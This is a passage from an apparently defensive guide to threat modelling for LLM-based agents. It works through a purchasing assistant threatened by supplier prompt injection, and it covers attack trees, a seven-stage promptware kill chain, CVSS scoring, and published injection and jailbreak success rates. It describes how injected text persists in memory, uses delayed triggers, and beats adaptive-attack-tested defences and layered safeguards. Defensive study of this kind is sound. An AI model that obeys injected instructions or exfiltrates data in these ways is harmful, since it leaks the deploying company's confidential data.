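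Attack trees don't show safeguards or how attackers respond to them. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) allows any step to have a countermeasure, which can have its own steps and be countered in turn. In the paper's example, a guard protects a data centre. An attacker can bribe the guard, steal the guard's keys, or overpower the guard, which takes both superior numbers and weapons. Cameras with remote surveillance counter all three attacks. The same tree includes a password defence that created new weaknesses. Attackers used dictionaries to guess simple passwords, so companies required complicated ones, which employees then wrote on sticky notes or reused on weaker systems.

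In the manufacturer's tree, the rule that separates bids is a countermeasure to "load together". The supplier's way round it is the assistant's memory. If the assistant stores a summary of a rival's bid and the summary follows it into the next session, the rival's prices and the supplier's instructions meet anyway. In true-or-false terms:

step succeeds = attempt ∧ ¬( separation ∧ ¬memory )

Here "separation" is true when the rule is in place, and "memory" is true when a rival's data can reach the supplier through memory. If separation is true and memory is false, the bracket is true and the step fails. If memory is true, the bracket is false and the supplier succeeds even with the rule in place. The manufacturer can respond by giving each supplier's sessions a separate memory, which adds another level to the tree.

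In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), the attacker and defender each choose which of their basic steps to activate. A team can use this model to select the safeguards it can afford and list the attacks that remain. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of such diagrams, attack–defence trees use the same kind of node for detecting an attack and for mitigating it, while a related method keeps the two apart. The distinction matters for agents because a report may come too late, so the manufacturer should mark which of its countermeasures stop a step and which only report it.

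### Kill chains

A kill chain lists, in order, the stages that attacks pass through, and unlike an attack tree, it covers attacks with many different goals. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, published the best-known one in 2011 for intrusions into computer networks. The attacker researches the target, prepares a weapon such as an infected document, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs software, sets up a channel for remote control, and finally carries out the goal of the attack. Defenders liked the model because blocking any one stage stops the attack.

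Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to prompt injection in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They argue that injected prompts now behave like malicious software, which they call promptware, and divide its progress into seven stages.

| Stage | What happens | In the purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's input | The assistant reads the supplier's bid |
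| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or its system prompt | Perhaps unnecessary, since emailing documents is part of the job |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text has the model find out what data and tools are within reach | The model looks for files that contain prices |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond a single use | It stays in a stored bid or in memory |
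| Command and control | The attacker sends fresh instructions | A note in memory has the assistant look for orders in the supplier's next email |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | An outgoing email carries the text to another company's assistant |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result it wanted | A rival's bid leaves the company |

Lockheed Martin's chain begins with reconnaissance, because an intruder studies a network from outside to find a way in. Promptware can get in without this step, since text on a web page may end up in an assistant that the attacker has never heard of. The information the attacker needs next, such as which files and tools are available, is often visible only from inside, and the model can look it up and act on it at once. Brodt and colleagues therefore place reconnaissance after entry. They also call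 it optional, because an attacker who writes a prompt for one known application can set every step in advance. That attacker must still have learned about the application somehow, but that research happens outside the chain.

Persistence takes two forms. An instruction in an archived bid comes back only when a search retrieves that bid, whereas an instruction in long-term memory comes back in every session. In the manufacturer's tree, the supplier may therefore have planted its text in last year's tender. Command and control requires both persistence and an application that fetches text the attacker can change.

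Attackers can skip or merge most of the stages, and none of the 36 incidents and studies in the paper includes all seven. This weakens the promise of the original kill chain, because blocking a stage stops only attacks that need it. The supplier may need only two stages, getting its text to the model and getting the bid out. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that initial access can be enough when the injected request is for something the model would do anyway. They use "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities it already has. In the ordinary sense, the supplier gains most of its privilege on entry, when its text gains the same access as a buyer's assistant.

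Brodt and colleagues also suggest judging an application's risk by how much of the chain it exposes, so one without persistence or routes for lateral movement counts as lower risk. This is a fair guide to how far an attack could spread, but a weaker guide to the damage at any one company, since two stages would be enough to ruin this manufacturer's tender.

Despite the name of their model, they recommend layered defence across all the stages rather than finding one link and breaking it, and they assume that injected text will get in. Their review covers input filters, human confirmation before the assistant writes to long-term memory, limits on the tools available for each sub-task, and checks on proposed actions. They found only three kinds of defence against lateral movement, three against command and control, and none against reconnaissance. Every measure they class as preventing an attack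 outright, rather than making it less likely, significantly restricted what the system could do.

They also describe how such layers fail. When several models must agree before an action goes ahead, they can all make the same mistake, which is the correlated failure described in the previous section. Another defence has the agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. An attacker can get around this with a delayed request, such as an instruction to do something the next time the user says thanks, which takes effect in a later exchange under a new plan.

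### What catalogues of attacks add

A team doesn't have to think up every branch itself. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage, such as initial access, persistence or exfiltration (getting data out). This helps most with the middle and bottom of a tree. An analyst who has listed email as the only route for stolen data can look through the exfiltration techniques for others. The analyst still has to decide which techniques the company's system permits, and whether they are alternatives (OR) or must succeed together (AND).

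The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its report AI 100-2, groups attacks by the attacker's objective, which may be to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output, extract private information or misuse the system. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, use much the same four headings for language models alone. They argue that taxonomies based on technique, lifecycle or system component can miss what attackers are after, and that knowing the objective helps defenders set better priorities. The objectives in both catalogues can serve as the roots of attack trees. If the manufacturer has drawn a tree only for the stolen bid, the heading for corrupted output should prompt someone to think of the falsified delivery date.

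Wang and colleagues also link objectives to the part under attack, such as the prompts or the model's weights, and to a technique. Much of their discussion of privacy covers attacks on the model itself, such as testing whether a record was in its training data or copying the model by querying it many times. Those attacks mostly concern the provider. Extracting the system prompt matters more to the company using the model, since a supplier who could read the assistant's instructions would write better injections.

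The "objectives" in these catalogues describe what the victim loses. "Privacy breach", for example, covers both a supplier who wants to learn a price and a blackmailer who wants personal data, who would take different routes through the system. The analyst therefore has to add who the attacker is and what they would do with the result.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how researchers classify prompt injection, notes that the NIST, ATLAS and OWASP catalogues each divide attacks along a different axis and share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. A team can reasonably take its roots from NIST and its steps from ATLAS, but it will have to match them by hand.

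### From single trees to general rules

A company with ten assistants and twenty goals to worry about would need a lot of trees. Many of them have the same shape, however. To steal data through indirect prompt injection, whatever the data is, an attacker has to get text in front of the model, the model has to have access to the data, and there has to be a way out:

theft requires: untrusted content ∧ private data ∧ external communication

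If the company removes any one of these, the attacker can't reach the goal at the root of any tree of this shape. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named the combination the "lethal trifecta". Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who connect tools themselves to avoid the combination even with a good filter, because a product that catches 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security.

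The ability to send data out is the hardest of the three to rule out, because so many tools can make web requests. A single tool may supply all three. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, which could read public reports an attacker might have filed, open private projects, and publish changes where outsiders could see them.

The trifecta covers theft and nothing else, so it would not have helped with the falsified delivery date. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which Willison's post helped to inspire, widens the last condition. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta argues, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

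- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

The purchasing assistant has all three properties. It can't give up [A], because it has to read suppliers' mail. It could compare bids with only [A] and [B] if it couldn't send messages or alter records, and it could answer routine mail with only [A] and [C] if it had no access to bids. The rule is less precise than the tree, though. On a strict reading, a session that contains only one supplier's mail and file, and can reply only to that supplier, has all three properties even though it contains no rival's bid to steal.

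Meta allows two exceptions. An agent that needs all three properties at once may have them under supervision, through a person's approval or some other reliable check. An agent may also switch from one pair to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web and then open internal systems, as long as it loses its ability to communicate at that point and doesn't get it back. The first exception depends on how reliable the supervision is, and Meta concedes that a user may confirm a warning blindly. Long-term memory also complicates the rule, because it can carry an attacker's text into a new session, which Meta describes as one with a fresh context window (an empty model input). A company would be wise to count writing to memory as changing state.

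An agent can obey the rule and still do harm. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, posting as simonw, objected to a diagram that labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state "safe", since it can cause damage without any private data. An assistant with only [A] and [C] could, for example, confirm an order that nobody placed. If the assistant had only [A] and [B], a supplier's hidden text could make it praise that supplier's bid in the comparison, and the buyer might award the contract as a result. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the things the rule doesn't prevent. It presents the rule as a guard against the most serious consequences of injection, and asks for defence in depth alongside it.

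### Objections to starting from goals

Nobody can prove that a list of goals is complete. Schneier admitted this about the attacks within a tree, and he recommended giving the tree to someone else to add to, then repeating the process, possibly over several months. Catalogues help find goals missing from the list. Choke points and general rules also stop attacks whose goals nobody wrote down, provided that those goals depend on the blocked step. The flattering comparison needs neither a rival's data nor an exit, so neither the separation of bids nor Meta's rule stops it. These replies answer only part of the objection, which is a good reason to go through the system element by element with STRIDE as well.

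Trees also grow quickly. If the supplier has three ways to plant its text, two ways to bring it together with a rival's bid, and three exits, the tree has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 paths, and every countermeasure can add more. The team can limit this growth by not refining paths that run through a step it has reliably closed. It can also reuse other people's work. Schneier notes that an analyst whose system includes PGP needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree. Similarly, the connector vendor could draw one tree for its product, and every customer could use the result if the vendor were willing to share it.

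Software can help draw attack trees. *Automated generation of attack trees with optimal shape and labelling* (2023) builds on a formal definition of what a tree means, which also lets an analyst check whether two trees that look different cover the same attacks. However, a program can only find routes in the system as described, so any connector left out of the description will also be missing from the generated tree.

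The team also has to guess who the attacker is. Schneier notes that graduate students who study a system's security are unlikely to try bribery, whereas organised criminals will risk prison. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on server security, warns that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires others to do the work, and that a skilled intruder's costs would be very different. It recommends modelling as many types of attacker as seem realistic.

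The manufacturer can postpone much of the guessing by working out which attacks are possible before estimating which are likely. If two suppliers' bids never share a session or a memory, the skill of whoever wrote the hidden text hardly matters. The team still has to guess when it decides which of the remaining branches are worth spending money on. Those guesses are harder for injection than for safes, because planting a sentence in a bid takes no special equipment and carries little risk of arrest.

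Some leaks have no attacker behind them at all. The assistant may simply send a bid to the wrong supplier. Engineers analyse accidents with a similar diagram, the fault tree, and the manufacturer can borrow the idea by putting an outcome at the root ("a supplier receives a rival's bid") in place of an attacker's goal. The tree then gains a branch for mistakes:

leak = ( ( planted text ∧ bids loaded together ) ∨ ( model error ∧ rival's bid open ) ) ∧ exit

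A filter for injected text does nothing about the new branch. Keeping the bids apart helps a little, since the assistant can't confuse two files if it has only one open, but it can still send that file to the wrong address. To prevent that, the manufacturer still needs its action gate to check attachments and message text. Meta's rule doesn't protect against this error, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes. The rule allows an agent that reads only trusted input to have both private data and a way to send it, so the agent can leak the data by sending it to one wrong recipient.

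## Worked risk assessments and tests of threat-modelling methods

An attack tree shows which routes lead to an attacker's goal, but a company still has to decide which routes to spend money on blocking. It can do this by scoring every step and combining the scores up the tree. Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi used this method for a healthcare assistant in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026). The assistant, a representative design rather than a system in use at a hospital, answers questions from patients and clinicians. An orchestrator, the software that plans and runs the assistant's tasks, connects the language model to patient records and to outside services such as translators.

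Nagaraja and Bahsi drew one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and cutting off access to those records. On a typical path, the attacker first gains a foothold, such as a stolen login, and then attacks from there. They call the foothold a precondition and the attack the execution step.

### Scoring a path with CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Part of the rating is an exploitability score, which measures how easy a flaw is to use. In version 3.1 the formula is:

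*E* = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

| Factor | What it describes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
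| UI, user interaction | Whether a legitimate user has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The easiest possible attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs neither privileges nor a user's help. It scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89.

Nagaraja and Bahsi matched each step with a similar published flaw and reused that flaw's ratings. They chose the easiest flaw to exploit if several fitted, and adapted the ratings of a related flaw if none did. They used the highest exploitability score among alternative steps, because the attacker will choose the easiest. If the attacker must complete several steps, together or in sequence, they used the lowest score, because the hardest step sets the difficulty. They counted harm only at the goal, so a step that appears in two trees has the same exploitability score in both.

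In the prompt-injection branch of the first tree, the attacker needs some control over the model's input, which they can get in five ways.

| Precondition | Exploitability | Attack complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's device | 3.89 | Low |
| Take over a user's account | 2.84 | Low |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Low |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | High |
| Steal an API key | 2.07 | Low |

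Any one of these preconditions is enough, so together they score 3.89. The execution step is the injection, direct or indirect. Its complexity is set by a majority vote of the preconditions. Four of the five have low complexity, so the injection does too, and it scores 3.89. The path score is the lower of the two stage scores, min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89.

For the harm, Nagaraja and Bahsi used the CVSS impact formula, in which C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability:

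impact = 6.42 × [ 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) ]

Tampered medical advice is a loss of integrity, so they set integrity to 0.56 and confidentiality and availability to zero, which gives an impact score of 3.60. Adding the path score and rounding up gives a base score of 7.5, which CVSS classes as high.

Before any defences are in place, 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees also score 7.5. An earlier study by Bahar and Wazan had found that CVSS ratings hardly vary between individual attacks on language models, and Nagaraja and Bahsi expected whole paths to differ more. They explain that the scores are similar because they chose attacks that are easy to carry out over a network and gave every goal one high impact value. They recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences on the same path.

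### Comparing defences on one path

A defence changes one or more of the four factors. Multi-factor login, for example, raises the privileges an attacker needs from low to high. Nagaraja and Bahsi also rated each defence's cost from 1 to 4, based on the engineering work, new infrastructure, running effort and disruption to users. The results for the prompt-injection path were as follows.

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost level |
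|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Harden one precondition (tie sessions to known devices) | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Harden execution (clean up the text, mark off data, block override phrases) | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and have a person approve risky actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

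Protecting users' devices lowers the path score only to 2.84, because the attacker can steal a login instead. Hardening execution achieves more and can cost less. However, the best strategy differs by branch. For attacks on the orchestrator, hardening execution alone lowers the base score to 5.3, the same as hardening everything. Ordinary software can check the execution controls, which include lists of permitted tasks, enforced task sequences and signed responses.

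In the last row, human approval makes the execution step harder but leaves the path score at 1.62, because the preconditions already limit it. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it can keep a company from paying twice for the same protection. But taking the minimum gives this result whenever the second barrier is no harder than the first, even if the two fail independently. The rule assumes the worst case in the earlier arithmetic, where a second layer stops nothing that the first one misses. An attacker who must steal a login and then get past a reviewer has a harder job than one who only has to steal the login.

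The formula also barely accounts for several guardrails on one step. Attack complexity has only two values, so once one guardrail has made it high, a second cannot raise it further. Nagaraja and Bahsi judged, but did not measure, that marking off data from instructions, at cost level 1, is enough to make complexity "high". This is optimistic, given that Zverev and colleagues found that rewording the prompt helped little.

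### Where the scores mislead

The majority vote on attack complexity causes a more serious problem. When equal numbers of preconditions have low and high complexity, the execution step is rated "high". Nagaraja and Bahsi call this default conservative, but it understates the danger, which is the opposite of what a conservative assumption normally does in a risk assessment.

Their example has two alternative preconditions, both of low complexity, followed by an injection that needs low privileges and scores 2.84. The company hardens only the first precondition. This ties the vote, so the injection's complexity becomes high and its score falls to 1.62, yet the attacker can still take the unchanged route through the second precondition.

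The vote can also lower the score just because a team wrote a longer list. Suppose somebody adds to the healthcare tree three obscure ways to control the prompt, all of high complexity. The tree now has four low-complexity and four high-complexity preconditions. The tie makes the injection's complexity "high", and the base score drops from 7.5 to 5.9 although the system hasn't changed.

A team can avoid both faults by scoring each route separately. For every precondition, it takes the lower of that precondition's score and the score of the execution step as reached from there, and then it takes the highest result:

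*E*(path) = max over *i* of min( *E*(*p*ᵢ), *E*(*V* given *p*ᵢ) )

In the two-precondition example, the open route keeps its old score until the company does something about it.

The tree omits a route that matters for the purchasing assistant from the earlier sections. Its five preconditions concern users' accounts, devices and sessions, and Nagaraja and Bahsi place both direct and indirect injection below them. A supplier who hides instructions in a bid needs none of the five. If the manufacturer copied this tree and hardened every precondition, it would get a score of 5.3 even though the supplier's route was undefended. Adding "send a bid" as a sixth precondition, at 3.89 and low complexity, would produce another tie and a base score of 5.9. Scoring each route separately would give 7.5, the same as with no defences.

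By design, monitoring does not change the CVSS scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that alerts, logs and audits reduce the damage after an attack but do not make any single attack harder to carry out. They still recommend these measures as a complement. However, CVSS rates one attack at a time, while much of a layered defence works by stopping later attacks. A company that compared defences by score alone would therefore rank monitoring as worthless, even though cutting off a persistent sender in the earlier example sharply reduced the chance of a successful attack.

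Version 3.1 also lacks factors that fit some harms well, including prompts that run up a company's bill and agents that call each other in endless loops. Nagaraja and Bahsi approximated these harms with the existing factors and suggest moving to version 4.0.

### The same assistant on a different scale

The companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, covers the same assistant but multiplies likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Likelihood depends on how much an attacker must know about clinical work and how technically difficult the attack is. The easiest path to a risk generally sets its likelihood. The study gives worked results only for the first goal:

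- A missed or false diagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20.
- Corrupted medication advice scores 4 × 4 = 16.
- An unauthorised procedure scores 3 × 4 = 12.
- One patient's data influencing another's care scores 3 × 3 = 9.

These products do little more than rank the risks. A score of 20 does not mean twice the expected harm of a score of 10, because the steps on the two scales do not represent equal amounts.

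The two studies have the same authors and assess the same system against largely the same attacks, so their ratings should be comparable. Their ratings for the five branches of the first tree are as follows.

| Branch | CVSS base score | Likelihood, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7.5 | 4 |
| Poorly managed model sessions | 7.5 | 3–4 |
| Orchestration errors | 7.5 | 2–3 |
| Tampering with the model | 7.5 | 2–3 |
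| Intercepted web session | 5.9 | 3 |

Intercepting the web session is the least serious branch under CVSS, but the companion study rates it at least as likely as orchestration errors or model tampering. This is partly to be expected, since likelihood and CVSS scores measure different things. But all five branches have the same impact value, so the CVSS ranking depends entirely on exploitability, which Nagaraja and Bahsi use to estimate likelihood. The companion study lowers the likelihood of tampering with an orchestrator because the attacker needs detailed knowledge of clinical workflows, which CVSS has no factor for. Neither study tested its ratings by attacking the assistant, and the companion study leaves validation by clinicians and security experts to future work. A company that used either ranking would therefore be relying on the judgement of two researchers.

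### Starting from assets

In his University of Tartu master's thesis, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, Karagjaur (2025) based his analysis on the assets worth protecting. He reviewed 45 sources and collected 24 kinds of attack. He then separated seven business assets, such as input data and model parameters, from seven system assets, the components that store or process them. For each threat, he recorded the asset, the weakness, the attacker's access and method, the resulting harm, and whether the attack harms the asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. He derived countermeasures from a security requirement for each threat.

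This format can reveal threats that a team working from one attacker's goal would miss. The manufacturer's search index contains embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that a search can find similar passages. Someone who obtains the embeddings can reconstruct much of the original text. The index may therefore leak bids to a person who never emails the assistant. The manufacturer's attack tree for the stolen bid omits this route because it covers only routes through the assistant.

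To validate the model, Karagjaur looked for its seven system assets in Mistral Small 3.1, a language model published for anyone to run. He gave a full point for each full match and half a point for a partial one. Six assets matched fully and the training system matched in part, for a completeness score of 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93.

That score shows that the boxes in the diagram exist in a real system, which is to be expected with labels as broad as "hardware" and "supporting IT infrastructure". It can't show whether the diagram leaves out part of the system. Karagjaur's asset model has no business asset for the output, for example, so a generated email containing a rival's prices has no obvious place in it. He also treated threats to the training system as inapplicable because he found no public description of how Mistral trains its models. For a company that rents its model, being unable to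 inspect part of the system is a reason for more caution, not for excluding threats. Karagjaur acknowledges that he did the scoring himself and that his bias may have affected it.

### Tests with human analysts

A stronger way to test a method is to give it to people who did not invent it and count the threats they find. In 2009, Andreas Opdahl and Guttorm Sindre did this in two controlled experiments, with 28 and 35 participants, that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which are diagrams of how someone could abuse a system's functions. Each participant worked alone on two tasks, using a different technique for each. Participants found more threats with attack trees, especially when they had no ready-made diagram of the system's normal uses to start from. They had similar opinions of the two techniques, and how much they liked a technique did not predict how well they did with it.

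This last result limits what a company can learn by asking its staff which method they prefer. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* cites a 2025 study by Schiele and Gadyatskaya as evidence that people with limited technical backgrounds can work with attack–defence trees. This finding is encouraging for a company without security specialists, but it does not show that such people would find the important threats.

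In a 2015 study, Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen measured the errors that 57 master's students made when using STRIDE. About a fifth of the threats the students reported were wrong, and they missed nearly two-thirds of the threats they should have found. The omissions are more worrying because the method is meant to be thorough. The participants were students and the system was conventional software, so the figures may not apply to experienced analysts or to language-model systems. They still suggest that a team should be cautious about treating a finished STRIDE table as complete.

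### Trees drawn by software

Manual analysis is slow, and software can now produce attack trees from a program's source code. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that does this with a series of language-model agents. One agent reads the code and describes the application, and another writes threat statements. For each threat, further agents build an attack tree. A separate text-matching model then links each step of the tree to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, before agents propose mitigations. Ordinary software checks the form of each result, for instance that a threat names components the application has. People can correct the work at three points.

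Leo and colleagues ran the system on seven sample applications and compared it with a single agent that produced everything in a single step. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three language models graded the results from 0 to 1, and a fourth could confirm or lower their grades.

| Average over the applications | Series of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
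| Quality of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Share of ATT&CK matches that hold up | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Quality of mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Attack steps found | 240 | 87 |
| Cost at list prices | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The series of agents has broader coverage, but the single agent does better on most measures of quality and costs a sixth as much. More steps are useful only if a reviewer has time to read them. Each application received exactly 12 threats, whether it was a chatbot or a factory system, which suggests that the tool determines the number, not the application.

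The evaluation measured how highly other language models rated the output. The raters agreed well with one another, and a judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel on 97.6% of the graded items it checked. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that all of these models could still share a blind spot. The researchers did not measure how often the system invents threats. They also did not compare its output with an independent list of the threats in each application, which they would need to calculate an omission rate like the one Scandariato and colleagues reported for students.

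The system also assigns a probability to each step and calculates how likely an attacker is to reach it. Those probabilities depend partly on how closely each step resembles the ATT&CK technique it was matched to, and the raters rejected 71% of these matches. A company would do better to use such a tool for a first draft of the tree and ignore the probabilities. The tool takes under ten minutes per application, so even a mediocre draft could save an analyst a good deal of work.

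### Choke points and success rates

The most useful results of the healthcare assessment come from the structure of its trees and hardly depend on the CVSS scores. In the third tree, which covers loss of access to patient records, all seven branches start from the same group of weaknesses: no limit on the rate of queries, poor session management, weak authentication, unchecked input, and interfaces that accept unlimited traffic. A team that drew seven separate trees might pay for seven defences before it noticed the overlap. The hospital would have to fix all five weaknesses, because any one of them is enough for an attacker. Stronger authentication alone, for example, would not change the path scores, since the unlimited interfaces are just as easy to exploit.

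Automated trees can hide this kind of overlap. Leo and colleagues note that their system analyses each threat separately, so a compromised account that enables two attacks appears twice. Their report lists techniques that several trees share, which helps, but a person still has to recognise that both trees involve the same account.

Karagjaur's thesis contains a small example of how poorly an assessment based on documentation can predict how often an attack succeeds. He marked jailbreaking as one of the less applicable threats to Mistral Small because the developer offered official countermeasures. He then sent the model 100 jailbreak prompts from a public collection and afterwards excluded 27 that relied on an accompanying image. Of the remaining 73, 57 produced harmful output without the optional safety setting and 51 with it. The setting puts an instruction to behave safely before the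 user's message, and the documentation he had reviewed gave no indication that this would stop only six more prompts.

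## Experiments on whether layers fail together

Experiments give a company a better idea of how often an attack gets through than documentation does. The easiest results to find concern a single layer, the model's own resistance to prompt injection. Developers publish them in system cards, which report the tests they ran before releasing a model. An attack's success rate is of little use without the number of attempts the testers allowed.

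### What the model stops by itself

The security firm Gray Swan runs an indirect injection test on models from several developers. Anthropic published results from this test when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes most of the figures below, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the one for Opus 4.8.

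| Model | Developer | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic's models perform best in figures that Anthropic chose to publish, but the comparison is more credible because the test belongs to an outside firm. Schneier concludes that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

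Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in the agent tests, so resistance to injected text and refusal of harmful requests don't always improve together. A new version can also be easier to jailbreak. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted both models after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks decline.

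Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks in some test scenarios fail however often the testers try, while in others they succeed early. GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern, with 3.1% after one attempt and 20.0% after 15, where independent attempts would give 38%. A company's own assistant may still be easy to attack, and an average over many scenarios can't show whether it is.

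An attack's chance of success also depends on how it reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the model had low failure rates against attacks typed into the chat and higher ones against attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which is how a supplier's email reaches the purchasing assistant. VentureBeat reports a wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time.

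Safeguards outside the model can add a lot of protection. Attacks on a browser agent running Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, however, the safeguards lowered the success rate over 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The model, the setting and the number of attempts all differ between these tests, so it is impossible to tell from them which one explains the difference. A company should still ask a vendor for the attack success rate at the number of attempts its own attackers could make.

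With Opus 5, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, but a true success rate of 2.3% per scenario would produce the same result about one time in twenty. Willison (2026) similarly cautions that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed at a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, and says he would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

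### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker may use attacks that a test did not include. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested published defences against attackers who knew each defence and adapted to it. Two defences that change the wording or layout of the prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of injections, but more than 95% once the attackers adapted. People who attacked these two defences by hand succeeded 265 times against one and 178 times against the other. One of the two defences marks off data from instructions, which Nagaraja and Bahsi judged sufficient to make an injection's complexity "high".

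*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that broke all eight indirect injection defences it tested. In the paper's own design, attackers get up to ten rounds against each defence and see how the defended agent responds. They also try material prepared against one agent on another they have never queried. The purchasing assistant's attacker is closer to the second case. A supplier that sends the manufacturer dozens of odd emails may attract attention, but it can practise on a similar assistant of its own if anyone can buy the model and the guard classifier.

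Developers rely on several layers partly because no single one is enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's approach as defence in depth and covers model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. But an adaptive attacker can also attack the combination. In a June 2025 study, McKenzie and colleagues defeated a whole pipeline of safeguards, but they did not estimate how much the failures of its parts overlapped.

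### Three measures of shared failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to estimate how much the failures of different safeguards overlap. They argue that the obvious experiment, attacking each safeguard separately and comparing which harmful requests get past each one, does not measure what a company usually wants to know. They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse.

| Quantity | What stays the same | The question for the purchasing assistant |
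|---|---|---|
| Shared weak points | The harmful request, while the attacker tailors a prompt to each safeguard | Can the supplier get the instruction to send a bid past each safeguard, using a different email for each? |
| Shared misses | The exact input | Does one email get past both safeguards? |
| Assembled result | Nothing, because the attacker works on the running system | How often does the supplier obtain the bid from the assistant as deployed? |

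The joint-miss formula given earlier applies only to shared misses. Two safeguards can have all the same weak points and still share no misses, if each catches every email the other misses. Neither shared weak points nor shared misses determine how well the combined system works, because an attacker can search for an email that gets past the whole system and because one layer may change what the next one receives.

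The experiment used 100 harmful requests and two small models that anyone can download, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around each:

- a guard classifier that checks both the prompt and the response;
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity, one at an early layer of the network and one in the middle;
- a filter for text that the model finds improbable;
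- a statistic that looks for odd strings of characters and uses no model;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- a wrapper that runs several slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote.

The researchers then used an automated search to attack each safeguard, using full information about how it worked. They ran the search three times against each safeguard and three times against the model with no safeguard.

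### What the seven safeguards had in common

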